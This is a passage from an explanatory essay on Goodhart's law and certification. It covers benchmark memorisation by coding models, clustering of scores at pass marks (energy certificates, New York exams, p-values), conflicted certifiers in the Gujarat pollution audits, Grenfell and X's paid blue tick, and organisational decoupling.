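The first fault is causal. Normally a model gets a high score because it can program, but a model that has seen the published fix can also get one by remembering it, without being any better at programming. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of public code. The fault would be adversarial if a company had deliberately included the problems in the training data to raise its score. Companies had a motive to do so, but both faults that OpenAI described can occur without it.

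The faulty tests do the most damage near the top of the scale, so the problem is partly extremal. Suppose 50 of the 500 problems had tests that reject any correct solution unless it closely resembles the original fix. A model that solves 250 problems is still clearly better than one that solves 150. But once a model can solve all 450 sound problems, it can score above 90% only by closely reproducing the original fixes to the other 50. That is easiest for a model that has seen those fixes, so the highest score may go to the model that remembers them best.

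There is a regressional element as well. One percentage point is only five problems, so when several models have close scores, the leader has probably had some luck. Averaging several runs of each model would reduce the luck, but it wouldn't remove remembered answers or repair the tests.

### Does the taxonomy explain or only sort?

The benchmark shows how much the kinds can overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that the kinds often occur together. Adversarial failure is defined by who breaks the link between measure and goal, whereas the other three are defined by how it breaks. An adversary has to exploit one of those three, for example by finding an extreme case that the test handles badly.

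*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes two further objections. The first is that regressional failure isn't an example of Goodhart's law, because the wine score was an imperfect measure before anyone awarded medals and is no worse afterwards. This is a fair point about the law's wording, but buyers who rely on the medal will still be disappointed, and anyone who looks for a cheat to explain their disappointment will waste time. The second objection is that the "adversarial" category is too broad. Manheim agreed that it needed more work and pointed to a later paper in which he had tried to divide it up.

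The care home is harder to classify. Its bedsore figures are accurate and the improvement is real, yet the residents are worse off overall. The case could count as adversarial because the manager is responding to a reward, or as extremal because the harm appears only when the manager pushes the figures to an extreme. The multitask model is more informative than either label because it explains why the harm occurs and estimates its size.

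The taxonomy is more useful for diagnosis, because each kind suggests a different check:

| Suspected kind | What an investigator could do | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Give the top scorers the same test again | Their average score falls |
| Extremal | Examine the goal directly among the very top scorers and those just below | The very top scorers are no better, or are worse |
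| Causal | Give the sign to some candidates at random | The goal doesn't improve |
| Adversarial | Test without warning, in a form the holder can't recognise | The holder does worse than in the usual test |

Testing a model on new programming problems would reveal whether it had memorised the old ones, but not whether its developer had intended it to.

To explain how far a measure and its goal diverge, a theory has to include the people who compete and what they want. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2018) describes a computer simulation in which agents compete on a proxy, and those who do badly may drop out and be replaced by imitators of the winners. Each agent also wants, to some degree, to serve the real goal. The simulated professions drift towards practices that serve the proxy, but they tend to settle at a stable level of corruption.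 That level depends on how much the proxy reveals about the goal and how strongly the agents want to serve it.

Braganza assumed the motives and didn't measure them, so the simulation can't show how corrupt any real profession is. But unlike the four categories, it predicts that two professions with equally poor measures should end up with different amounts of corruption if the people in one care more about the work.

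## Pass marks and what happens around them

A test often measures a quality on a scale, but the certifier reports only whether the result reached a pass mark. A spoon that is 93% silver and one that is 95% silver both get the lion mark, so a buyer who relies on it can't tell which has more silver. Anyone seeking certification has a strong reason to care about the few points around the pass mark and little reason to care about the rest of the scale.

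Suppose a mark is worth £10,000 to any firm that holds it, each extra point of quality costs £1,000, and the pass mark is 50. A firm at 45 spends £5,000 to reach 50, comes out £5,000 ahead and stops there. A firm at 38 would have to spend £12,000, so it doesn't try. A firm at 60 earns the same £10,000 as a firm at 50, so if its extra ten points cost money to maintain, it would save by letting its quality fall to 50.

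Now suppose one firm starts at each score from 30 to 69. The nine firms at 41 to 49 all climb to 50, while the firm at 40 stays where it is because it would only break even by climbing. The number of firms with the mark rises from 20 to 29, and ten of them have exactly 50 points. Buyers can't tell from the mark whether a firm has 50 points or 69.

Schools face a similar calculation when officials judge them by how many pupils reach a "proficient" score. A pupil who rises from just below the line to just above it adds to the count, but one who makes the same progress far below it does not. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago's schools after the federal No Child Left Behind law introduced such a system in 2002, and after similar local reforms in 1996. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for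 the weakest, who were in the same position as the firm at 38. The pupils in the middle may well have learned more. The required score differed between grades and years, and the results suggest that when it changed, teachers shifted their attention to the pupils near it.

### How researchers detect the effect

When people aim for a pass mark, their scores tend to leave a gap just below it and a cluster at or just above it. Economists call this "bunching", and they developed ways to measure it by studying taxpayers who keep their income just under the level where a higher tax rate begins. The usual method has three steps:

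1. Count how many people or firms have each score.
2. Leave out the scores near the pass mark and fit a smooth curve to the rest.
3. Use the curve to estimate how many scores would have been near the line if the line hadn't mattered, and compare that with the actual number.

If the curve predicts 1,000 firms at 45 to 49 and 200 at 50, but the actual numbers are 700 and 500, about 300 firms have probably raised their scores to 50. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), which looks for money launderers who split payments to stay below banks' alert levels, sets out two assumptions behind such estimates: people move their scores in only one direction and by a limited amount, and scores far enough from the pass mark haven't been moved.

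Scores can cluster just above a pass mark for different reasons. The firm at 45 may have improved its work, or an inspector may have written 50 for a firm that earned 47. Firms that scored 47 may also not have disclosed their scores, which would leave a gap below the pass mark but no matching surplus above it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need other evidence, such as a change in the rules or a second measurement that nobody had a reason to alter.

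### Energy certificates in Ireland, France and Britain

In Ireland, an assessor records more than 130 features of a home, and software uses them to estimate the energy it needs per square metre each year. That estimate determines the home's grade, which is one of fifteen from A1 down to G. The grade drops from C3 to D1 at 225 kilowatt-hours, for example. Each step up in grade is associated with a price about 1% higher on average. The software displays the grade throughout the assessment, so the assessor can see how changing an entry would affect it.

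Collins and Curtis (2018), in *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, studied homes whose owners had received a state grant for work such as insulation or a new boiler. After the work, the assessor rated each home and estimated what its rating had been before. The "before" ratings formed a fairly smooth curve, but the "after" ratings clustered on the better side of most grade boundaries. The clusters held about 5,100 more homes (4.5% of the total) than the smooth curve predicted. Clustering was strongest where the letter changed, as between C3 and D1.

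The same software produced both sets of ratings, so it is unlikely to have caused the clusters. But the comparison can't separate honest work from cheating, because nobody had a reason to use either to improve a "before" rating. Collins and Curtis therefore looked for signs of cheating among assessors. Of those with at least 300 assessments, none was more likely than the others to give ratings close to a boundary. Most counties had similar amounts of clustering, and competition between assessors explained little of it.

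Homes just on the better side of a grade boundary had more low-energy lighting than other homes. An assessor who sees that a home has narrowly missed a grade can advise the owner to change some bulbs, which is cheap and easy, or can enter a higher percentage without any bulbs being changed. In their conference slides, *Distortions in the distribution of BERs*, Collins and Curtis had called the lighting "manipulated" but said the intent was hard to identify. In the article, they thought the simplest explanation was that the bulbs were real, though only audits of the homes could settle it. The lack of assessors with suspicious results is weak evidence of honesty, since a habit that all assessors shared would leave no outliers. In *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, Hyland, Alberini and Lyons took clustering in Irish certificates as a sign that assessors are more lenient near the boundaries.

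The French evidence points more clearly to misreporting. Lu and Spaenjers (2025), in *Energy labels, misreporting, and heuristic hedonic models*, concluded that certified technicians had caused at least part of the clustering by intentionally misreporting homes' energy use. In an earlier version, *Energy Labels, House Prices, and Efficiency Misreporting* (2023), Lu and Spaenjers estimated that technicians who did this understated energy use by only 0.7% to 1.9% of the threshold on average, or 1.4 to 3.8 kilowatt-hours at a threshold of 200.

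Such small changes are worth making because buyers pay for the grade. A British certificate shows both a score from 1 to 100 and a band from A to G. *The simpler the better?* (Sejas-Portillo, Moro and Stowasser, 2025) found in data on more than 7 million sales that prices jump at the boundaries between bands, even though buyers can see from the scores that two homes one point apart are nearly the same. Some buyers may have a good reason to care about the band, for example if they plan to let the home and the law sets a minimum. Others seem to rely on the band instead of the more precise score.

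A building can also cross a band boundary when nobody has improved it or tried to deceive. Talavera, Tian and Zhang (2026) found in *Temperature-Induced Bias in Energy Performance Certification* that scores vary with the temperature on the day of the assessment, particularly where assessors verify less of what they enter. They estimated that this could shift the value of a property near a boundary by £5,220 to £7,250. *EPC Mirage* (2026) describes another cause in commercial buildings in England and Wales, whose ratings depend on carbon emissions. When officials lower the emissions they attribute to each unit of electricity, a building can move up a band even if it uses as much electricity as before.

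### New York's exam scores

A change in New York's grading rules made it possible to tell manipulation from effort. For a standard high-school diploma, pupils needed at least 65 out of 100 on each of five core Regents exams. A lesser diploma, which the state was phasing out, required only 55. Teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the papers, and they had to re-mark any maths or science paper that scored 60 to 64.

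In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues examined about 1.6 million exams that New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They estimated that teachers had raised about 6% of all scores to reach a pass mark, including 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. They counted only each pupil's first attempt, because pupils who retake an exam until they pass could also create a cluster of scores at the pass mark.

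Pupils could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that turned raw points into final scores. Teachers were not simply correcting errors either, because that would have lowered some scores too. In English, one extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, so it could raise a 61 to 65 but a 60 only to 64. The surplus in English extended several points above 65, as expected if teachers were adding points. In maths and science, where teachers could make smaller changes, nearly all of the surplus was at exactly 65.

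In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the pattern. That May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. The city then tried out marking at central sites in 2012 and extended it to all its high schools by 2013. The table shows the estimated share of near-miss scores that teachers raised to 65 or more:

| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
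|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |

By June 2013 the manipulation had disappeared everywhere. If pupils' extra effort had caused the clusters, moving the papers to another building would not have removed them.

Dee and colleagues found no sign that teachers were protecting their pay or their school's rating. Manipulation was already common before the federal and city systems for rating schools were introduced, and it was slightly less common in schools in a bonus scheme tied partly to exam results than in other schools. Teachers also raised scores on optional exams such as physics. They most likely wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Whether a pupil benefited depended heavily on the school. The share of near-miss scores that teachers raised ranged from about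 24% in some schools to 56% in others.

Dee and colleagues tested whether raising scores helped pupils by comparing those near the pass mark with those well above it, before and after the reforms. A raised score increased a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it reduced the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 percentage points, apparently because pupils who passed this way didn't have to learn the basics.

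After the reforms, about half of the pupils whose scores teachers would once have raised retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. About 23% would not have graduated with or without a raised score. Another 17% did not graduate but would have with a raised score, and about 10% studied more and went on to advanced courses. The old practice therefore helped more pupils to graduate than it kept from advanced work, although these figures don't measure how much a diploma or advanced work was worth to them (barely earning a diploma added little or nothing to pay in Florida and Texas). A teacher grading a paper at 63 could not reliably tell which group the pupil belonged to.

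### Statistical significance as a pass mark

Researchers have their own pass mark, p < 0.05. A p-value is the probability, if there were no effect, of getting a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. Researchers often calculate it from z, which is their estimate divided by its standard error. When z is above 1.96, p is below 0.05 and the result counts as "statistically significant", which usually makes it easier to publish.

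A z of 1.95 gives a p-value of 0.051 and a z of 1.97 gives 0.049, although the evidence is almost identical. The New York estimate for advanced courses, a fall of 9.8 points with a standard error of 5.1, has a z of 1.92 and so narrowly misses the 0.05 cutoff. The estimate is somewhat uncertain, but hardly more so than if z had been 1.97.

Results can cluster just above 1.96 because of p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one passes. The number of published results can also jump at 1.96 because of publication bias, where insignificant results go unpublished. Honest effort is a less likely cause here than with house insulation. A larger study of a real effect tends to produce a larger z, but chance typically moves z by about one unit in either direction, so researchers can't reliably plan a study to reach 1.97.

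Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials in leading economics journals. The results showed a small cluster just above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a small gap just below it. Using a model of how results reach publication, they estimated that a significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. An earlier estimate for studies that used instrumental variables, a method of inferring cause and effect without an experiment, was 4.72 times.

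Preregistration is meant to limit p-hacking by having researchers publicly record a study in advance, so that others can see whether they later changed course. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended. Among results within half a unit of the 1.96 significance threshold, they found that those from preregistered trials were about as likely to be significant as the rest.

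A registration can be little more than an announcement of a study, while a full pre-analysis plan also specifies which hypotheses the researchers will test and how. Among preregistered trials, results near the threshold for statistical significance were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant when the trial had such a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely as insignificant ones to be published with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely without one. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, so part of the difference may be that more careful researchers write them.

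Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) conclude in the published version of their study, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, that preregistration often involves no plan, or too little detail to constrain what researchers do with their data. Preregistration has itself become a kind of mark, and readers who trust it without reading the plan may wrongly assume that the analysis was constrained. The American Economic Association's journals have required authors to register field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the results from those journals came from preregistered trials. Some of the articles had probably been submitted before the rule, but authors could also comply by registering after the trial was over.

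Another approach is to remove the reward for meeting the threshold. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees, before anyone knows the results, to publish the study, so a p-value of 0.049 gives it no better chance of publication than 0.051. Psychologists who use this format report more results that fail to support their hypotheses.

### The case for pass marks

Many decisions that depend on a mark are yes-or-no. A landlord either may or may not let a flat, so someone has to set a threshold even if the certificate shows a score. The UK government's *Improving the energy performance of privately rented homes* sets out plans for higher minimum standards in England and Wales, including one for the building's fabric. A minimum that the landlord has to meet helps a tenant in a cold flat in a way that a good average across the city does not.

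A fixed line also settles disputes. If a silversmith and a customer disagree about whether a teapot contains enough silver, they can have it assayed against the 92.5% standard. Pass marks are also easy to use. Most people choosing a home would struggle to say what 223 kilowatt-hours per square metre means for them, but they can see that a C is better than a D.

Clustering can even be a sign that a pass mark is working. If Collins and Curtis are right about the light bulbs, the grade boundaries led some Irish owners to make improvements they would otherwise have skipped. They suggest that countries with a continuous scale, such as Germany, might save more energy by adding grades. In the example at the start of this section, nine firms together spent £45,000 to add 45 points of quality. If those points were worth more than £45,000 to customers, the pass mark did some good, even though the firms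 stopped at 50.

A certifier who wants the firm at 38 to improve could add a lower grade. Suppose the marks are at 40 and 50, and each is worth £5,000. The firm at 38 now has a reason to spend £2,000 to reach 40. But the firm at 45 already has the lower mark and would have to spend £5,000 to gain another £5,000, so it has no reason to improve. Extra grades give more firms something to aim for, but they can weaken the incentive to reach each one.

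The loss of detail matters less when extra quality above the pass mark makes little difference. Someone buying a spoon hardly needs to know whether it is 93% or 95% silver, but a patient choosing a surgeon for a difficult operation would want to know much more than whether the surgeon had passed.

### Why a certifier may choose to reveal little

A private certifier may choose a pass mark because it can earn more by revealing less. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed this in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In the model, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers don't. The certifier has no competitors and can measure quality perfectly. It announces in advance its fee and what it will reveal.

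Suppose the goods' values to buyers are spread evenly between £0 and £100. If the certifier reveals each good's exact value, the most profitable fee is £25. Sellers whose goods are worth more than £50 pay it. The rest sell without a certificate for £25, the average value of their goods. A seller with a £50 good would end up with £25 either way. Half the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of £12.50 per seller.

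Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, whatever the quality of their goods, and charges just under £50. If buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, every seller will pay. Certified goods are worth £50 on average, so they sell for £50, and the certifier keeps almost all of it. It earns nearly four times as much this way, though buyers can learn nothing about quality from the certificate.

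If some goods are harmful, the certifier does better by refusing them, because they would lower the price of everything it certifies. It then sets a pass mark at the lowest acceptable quality and doesn't reveal how far a good exceeds that mark.

How much a certifier can charge depends heavily on what buyers think of goods without the mark. Most websites without a privacy seal were trustworthy, so visitors had little reason to assume the worst of them, and a certifier could not have charged nearly so much for a seal. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This may not always happen. In *Certification, Manipulation and Competition*, Civel, Creti and colleagues found more manipulation of French energy certificates where certifiers faced more competition. This may be because the rules fix what a French certificate shows, so certifiers can attract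 customers with better grades but not by revealing more.

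## When the certifier has interests of its own

The certifier in Lizzeri's model might reveal very little, but it never passes anything that should fail. Real certifiers sometimes do, and they often have a reason to, because the holder usually chooses the certifier and pays the fee. When the certifier passes a bad product, the holder can sell it and the certifier keeps a client. The harm falls on the buyer who relied on the mark, or on people who never saw it, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory.

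Suppose a client will pay a certifier £20,000 in future fees, but only if its product passes. If the public learned of a false pass, the certifier would lose business worth £1 million. The certifier can therefore expect to make money from a false pass whenever the chance of exposure is below 2%.

### What a certifier's reputation is worth

The £1 million is the value of the certifier's reputation, and the usual defence of paid certification is that nobody would risk so much for one client. This defence is strongest when buyers soon discover false passes. A company that certified leaking kettles would hear about it within weeks. With credence goods, such as repairs and medical treatment, buyers may never learn that a pass was false, so the chance of exposure can be far below 2%.

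Reputation is also a weaker deterrent when many certifiers issue the same certificate. If ten of them share a mark and a scandal costs them £1 million between them, the one responsible may lose only £100,000. If a false pass earns it £20,000, it can then expect to profit whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%.

Certifiers also have a reputation among the holders of their marks, who may want something different from what the public wants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that an auditor known for leniency is more likely to get hired. They cite Strobl and Xia's comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

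Still, certifiers that depend on holders for their income aren't always lenient. BBBOnLine charged the websites it approved but examined them closely. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that, even in the market where they found widespread false reporting, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large auditors, but add that in the United States even having such auditors hasn't kept reports reliably accurate without oversight.

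### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. They report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor. On paper, the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

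Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. But a plant that filed no report risked closure, so plants kept buying reports, which had largely replaced the measurements they were supposed to record.

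The researchers worked with the Board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants and made four changes for them in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
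3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. The table compares the colleges' readings with the auditors' for particulates, the fine solid and liquid matter in chimney gases. "Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

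| Particulate readings | Auditors | Independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants under the old system, about 56% of readings were within the limit in the independent checks, while the auditors reported about 85%. The 29-percentage-point difference is the rate of false passes. The new system cut that rate by 23 points, or about 80%, but some false reporting continued, as the surplus of particulate readings just under the limit shows.

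Advance notice of audits probably explains little of the gap. Plants could have run their pollution controls properly for the day, so that an honest auditor recorded a low reading. But auditors announced their visits under the new system too, and most of the gap still disappeared. A one-day clean-up would also be unlikely to leave so many plants just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system, so the system did not succeed simply by attracting more honest auditors.

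A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that pollution was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

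The share of readings that were truly within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Pollution fell mainly because the worst plants polluted less. Many of them would still have failed an honest test, so a regulator that counted only passes would have missed most of the benefit. The Board's penalties probably explain why the improvement came mainly from the worst plants. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

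All the treated plants got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, but it does offer some clues. Reported pollution at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Everyone in the new system got accuracy pay at the same time, though, so something else that changed then could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked were also more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

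The changes probably also depended on one another. If no one checked their work, auditors who got a higher fee could simply keep the extra money. If plants still chose their auditors, a lenient one would have a good chance of being hired again even if the colleges found mistakes. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little still couldn't afford to take the readings.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive". The experiment lasted only two years, and they warned that the people who repeated the readings might eventually collude with auditors.

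### The factory fire in Karachi

In August 2012 RINA, an Italian certification company, certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. A Pakistani subcontractor had audited the factory. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Officials reported that locked exits and barred windows had made it hard for workers to escape.

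SA8000 covers subjects including child labour, pay, working hours, and health and safety. Auditors examine documents, walk through the site and talk to workers. The certificate recorded that the factory met the standard. A clothing company abroad could reasonably infer that the workers would be able to escape a fire, since emergency exits are a basic part of workplace safety.

In 2020 an anti-terrorism court in Karachi found that arsonists had started the fire after the factory's owners refused to pay extortion money. Auditors could not have been expected to predict arson, but workers need a way out however a fire starts. Bars on windows are harder to hide from an auditor than a locked door, which a manager can unlock for the day of the audit.

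The fire doesn't prove that the fee influenced the audit. The auditors may have been careless, or the managers may have prepared the factory for the audit. Researchers can separate these explanations with an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but usually not from a single disaster.

### The certificates examined after Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread over the outside of the building through cladding added during a refurbishment. The panels, called Reynobond 55 PE, had two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry examined how such products had obtained reassuring certificates.

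The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products, issued a certificate for Reynobond panels in 2008. According to the certificate, the panels could be regarded as having a "Class 0" surface, the class that government guidance then gave for the outside walls of tall buildings. Class 0 covers how flames spread across a surface and how much heat the material gives off in a small test. It doesn't show what happens when a fire reaches the plastic inside a panel on a real wall.

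The certificate appeared to cover more than the tests did. Some tests used a fire-retardant version of the panel. The standard version had done fairly well when riveted flat, but Arconic, the manufacturer, also sold it folded into box-like "cassettes", the form used at Grenfell. By 2005 Arconic had test results showing that the cassettes burned much more dangerously, but the BBA didn't have those results. Many people in the building industry took Class 0 to mean that a panel was suitable for a tall building, and the certificate gave them little reason to think the shape mattered.

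The Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. A certifier that charged manufacturers nothing could also have been deceived. But the Inquiry also blamed the BBA's incompetence, and found that the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and being rigorous for the people who relied on its certificates.

The insulation had similar problems. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on the tower, passed a fire test on a full-size wall in 2014 after adding fire-resistant boards that its marketing didn't mention. Even an honest pass would have applied only to the exact combination of materials tested, but Celotex promoted the insulation for tall buildings in general. Local Authority Building Control, which represents council building inspectors, also certified insulation products. The Inquiry found that it failed to take basic steps to check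 that these certificates were accurate and was too willing to accept the manufacturers' wording.

### X's blue tick

A certifier can also change what a mark means without changing how it looks. On Twitter, a blue tick beside a name meant that the company had verified the account. *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026) gives the example of a fan who finds ten accounts with the same singer's name and uses the tick to pick out the real one.

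Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and within weeks the company was selling its verification tick to subscribers for about $8 a month. That November, an account with a paid tick and the name of the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. The real company apologised for the confusion. A flat fee without an identity check doesn't keep impostors out, and the tick may be worth more to them than to honest users.

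In Lizzeri's model, the most profitable certifier also gave the same certificate to everyone who paid, but buyers knew the policy, so they weren't deceived about what the certificate meant. Twitter (now X), by contrast, was selling a mark that many people had learned to trust under different rules.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One concerned the design of the tick that marks accounts as "verified", and the others concerned X's public archive of advertisements and researchers' access to data. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports the Commission's view that anyone could buy "verified" status without X meaningfully checking who they were. The Polish regulator's summary, UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the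 DSA* (2025), points out that the Act doesn't require platforms to verify anyone. The tick breached the Act because it suggested that X had verified these users.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) also covers X's financial incentives, the risk that people would abuse the tick, and the way X's algorithm promoted accounts that had one. X replied that users generally knew about the tick's new meaning, that Twitter's old system had its own shortcomings, and that any verification system will make mistakes. It also questioned the value of a survey the Commission had used as evidence.

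X was right that the old tick was imperfect, but a system that sometimes misidentifies people is still different from one that barely checks. A tick deceives nobody if everyone reads it as "this person pays for X", so the more important question is whether users understood the change, and the Commission was not persuaded that they did.

In March 2026, X told the Commission how it proposed to change the tick, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026). BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that by July X had changed the label from "verified" to "premium". That month the Commission also accepted X's plan for the advertising archive and researchers' access. It gave X six months to carry out the changes, after which X must submit an independent audit of them. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan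 to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that the EU's Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had considered the audit measures insufficient.

X appealed against the fine in February 2026. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the appeal, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that it had a solid case and would defend it in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

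The new label is more accurate, since X can easily tell who has paid. But readers who remember the old tick may never look at the label. Samyn and Rossetti argue that X should also change how its algorithm treats accounts with a tick, because scammers can still use the tick. A simple test of whether the tick still misleads would be to show users an account that has one and ask them whether X has checked who owns the account.

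### When certifiers shut firms out

A certifier can also refuse a mark to a firm that deserves it. In *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)*, Fromer (2017) argues that American law makes this too easy. The law does require anyone who registers a certification mark to submit the standards for it, and forbids them to sell the kind of goods they certify or to discriminate against firms that meet the standards. But the standards can be so vague that it is hard to show that a firm meets them. A certifier with clear standards can also change them without oversight so that a particular firm no longer qualifies.

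Fromer gives three examples:

- A certifier refused to certify a kosher restaurant in New York until it changed its name.
- The producer of an independent film about a serial killer couldn't get an R rating, which admits under-17s with an adult, and complained that much gorier films from outside the independent sector had received one.
- A watchmaker in Switzerland couldn't use the "Swiss Made" mark because some of its watches' value came from abroad, although much of it was Swiss.

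The restaurant's certifier may have thought that the name would offend religious customers. But a diner who sees a kosher mark is likely to assume that it concerns only the food and its preparation. If the certifier also judges names, a restaurant with kosher food can lose customers who would have eaten there.

Changes to a standard can be hard to judge when the certifier has interests of its own. Suppose a country's largest watchmakers control a national mark and raise the required domestic share of a watch's value from 50% to 80%. This could help buyers, who may have assumed that the whole watch was made there. It could also deny the mark to a cheaper rival that imports its parts. The new rule would be the same either way, so its wording alone can't show why the watchmakers adopted it.

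For this reason, Fromer doesn't want the law to freeze standards. She proposes that certifiers publish their standards and the reasons for their decisions, let affected firms comment on changes, and face random audits. Competition law would deal with abuses that these procedures missed.

Wrongful refusals are harder for customers to notice than false passes. In the trade of 1,000 firms, half of them good, 90% of good firms and 10% of bad ones passed a strict test, so a marked firm had a 90% chance of being good. If the certifier turns away half of the good firms that pass, the mark goes to 225 good firms and 50 bad ones. A marked firm still has an 82% chance of being good, so customers who buy only from marked firms will see little wrong. But the number of good firms without the mark rises from 50 to 275. These firms lose business, and customers who avoid them have fewer good firms to choose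 from and may pay more.

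## Do certified organisations perform better?

An organisation can earn a certificate without bribing or deceiving anyone and still work much as it did before. This is called decoupling. For example, a factory writes the manual that a standard requires and a manager updates it before each audit, but the people on the shop floor rarely open it. Paying auditors differently, which helped in Gujarat, may not prevent decoupling, because an honest auditor who checks the manual will find it in order.

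### Legitimacy and the audit of paperwork

The idea comes from *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argues that organisations set up many departments, procedures and programmes to gain legitimacy, even when these seem to do little for the work itself. An organisation that looks the way people expect can get money and support more easily and is harder to accuse of negligence. But general rules often fit local work badly. Following them to the letter would get in the way, but an organisation that dropped them would lose legitimacy. So it keeps the formal structure, lets its staff sort out the work informally, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap between the two.

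Meyer and Rowan wrote, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the results. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can discredit a school graduate. Meyer and Rowan didn't think of decoupling as fraud. Staff who believe in their organisation often work hard behind the scenes, and ignoring a rule that doesn't fit may be the best way to do the work.

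The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related claim in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch everything a large organisation does, so they check whether it has a system for checking itself, which Power called the "control of control". The audit then tests the records of the work rather than the work itself. This can happen with ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, which requires a firm to document its processes, correct faults and review its own performance, but doesn't set a level of quality for the product. Richard Buetow, a quality director at Motorola, was exaggerating when he joked that a firm could get certified for making concrete life jackets as long as it followed its documented procedures, since the standard also requires a firm to find out what its customers need.

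Both claims are testable. If decoupling is common, certified organisations should gain customers or funds while their measured practice barely changes. If practice improves after certification and stays improved when no audit is due, that would be evidence against decoupling. Power's claim would be supported if audits pass sites that have complete records but bad results, and weakened if auditors' verdicts closely follow results.

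### Selection and improvement

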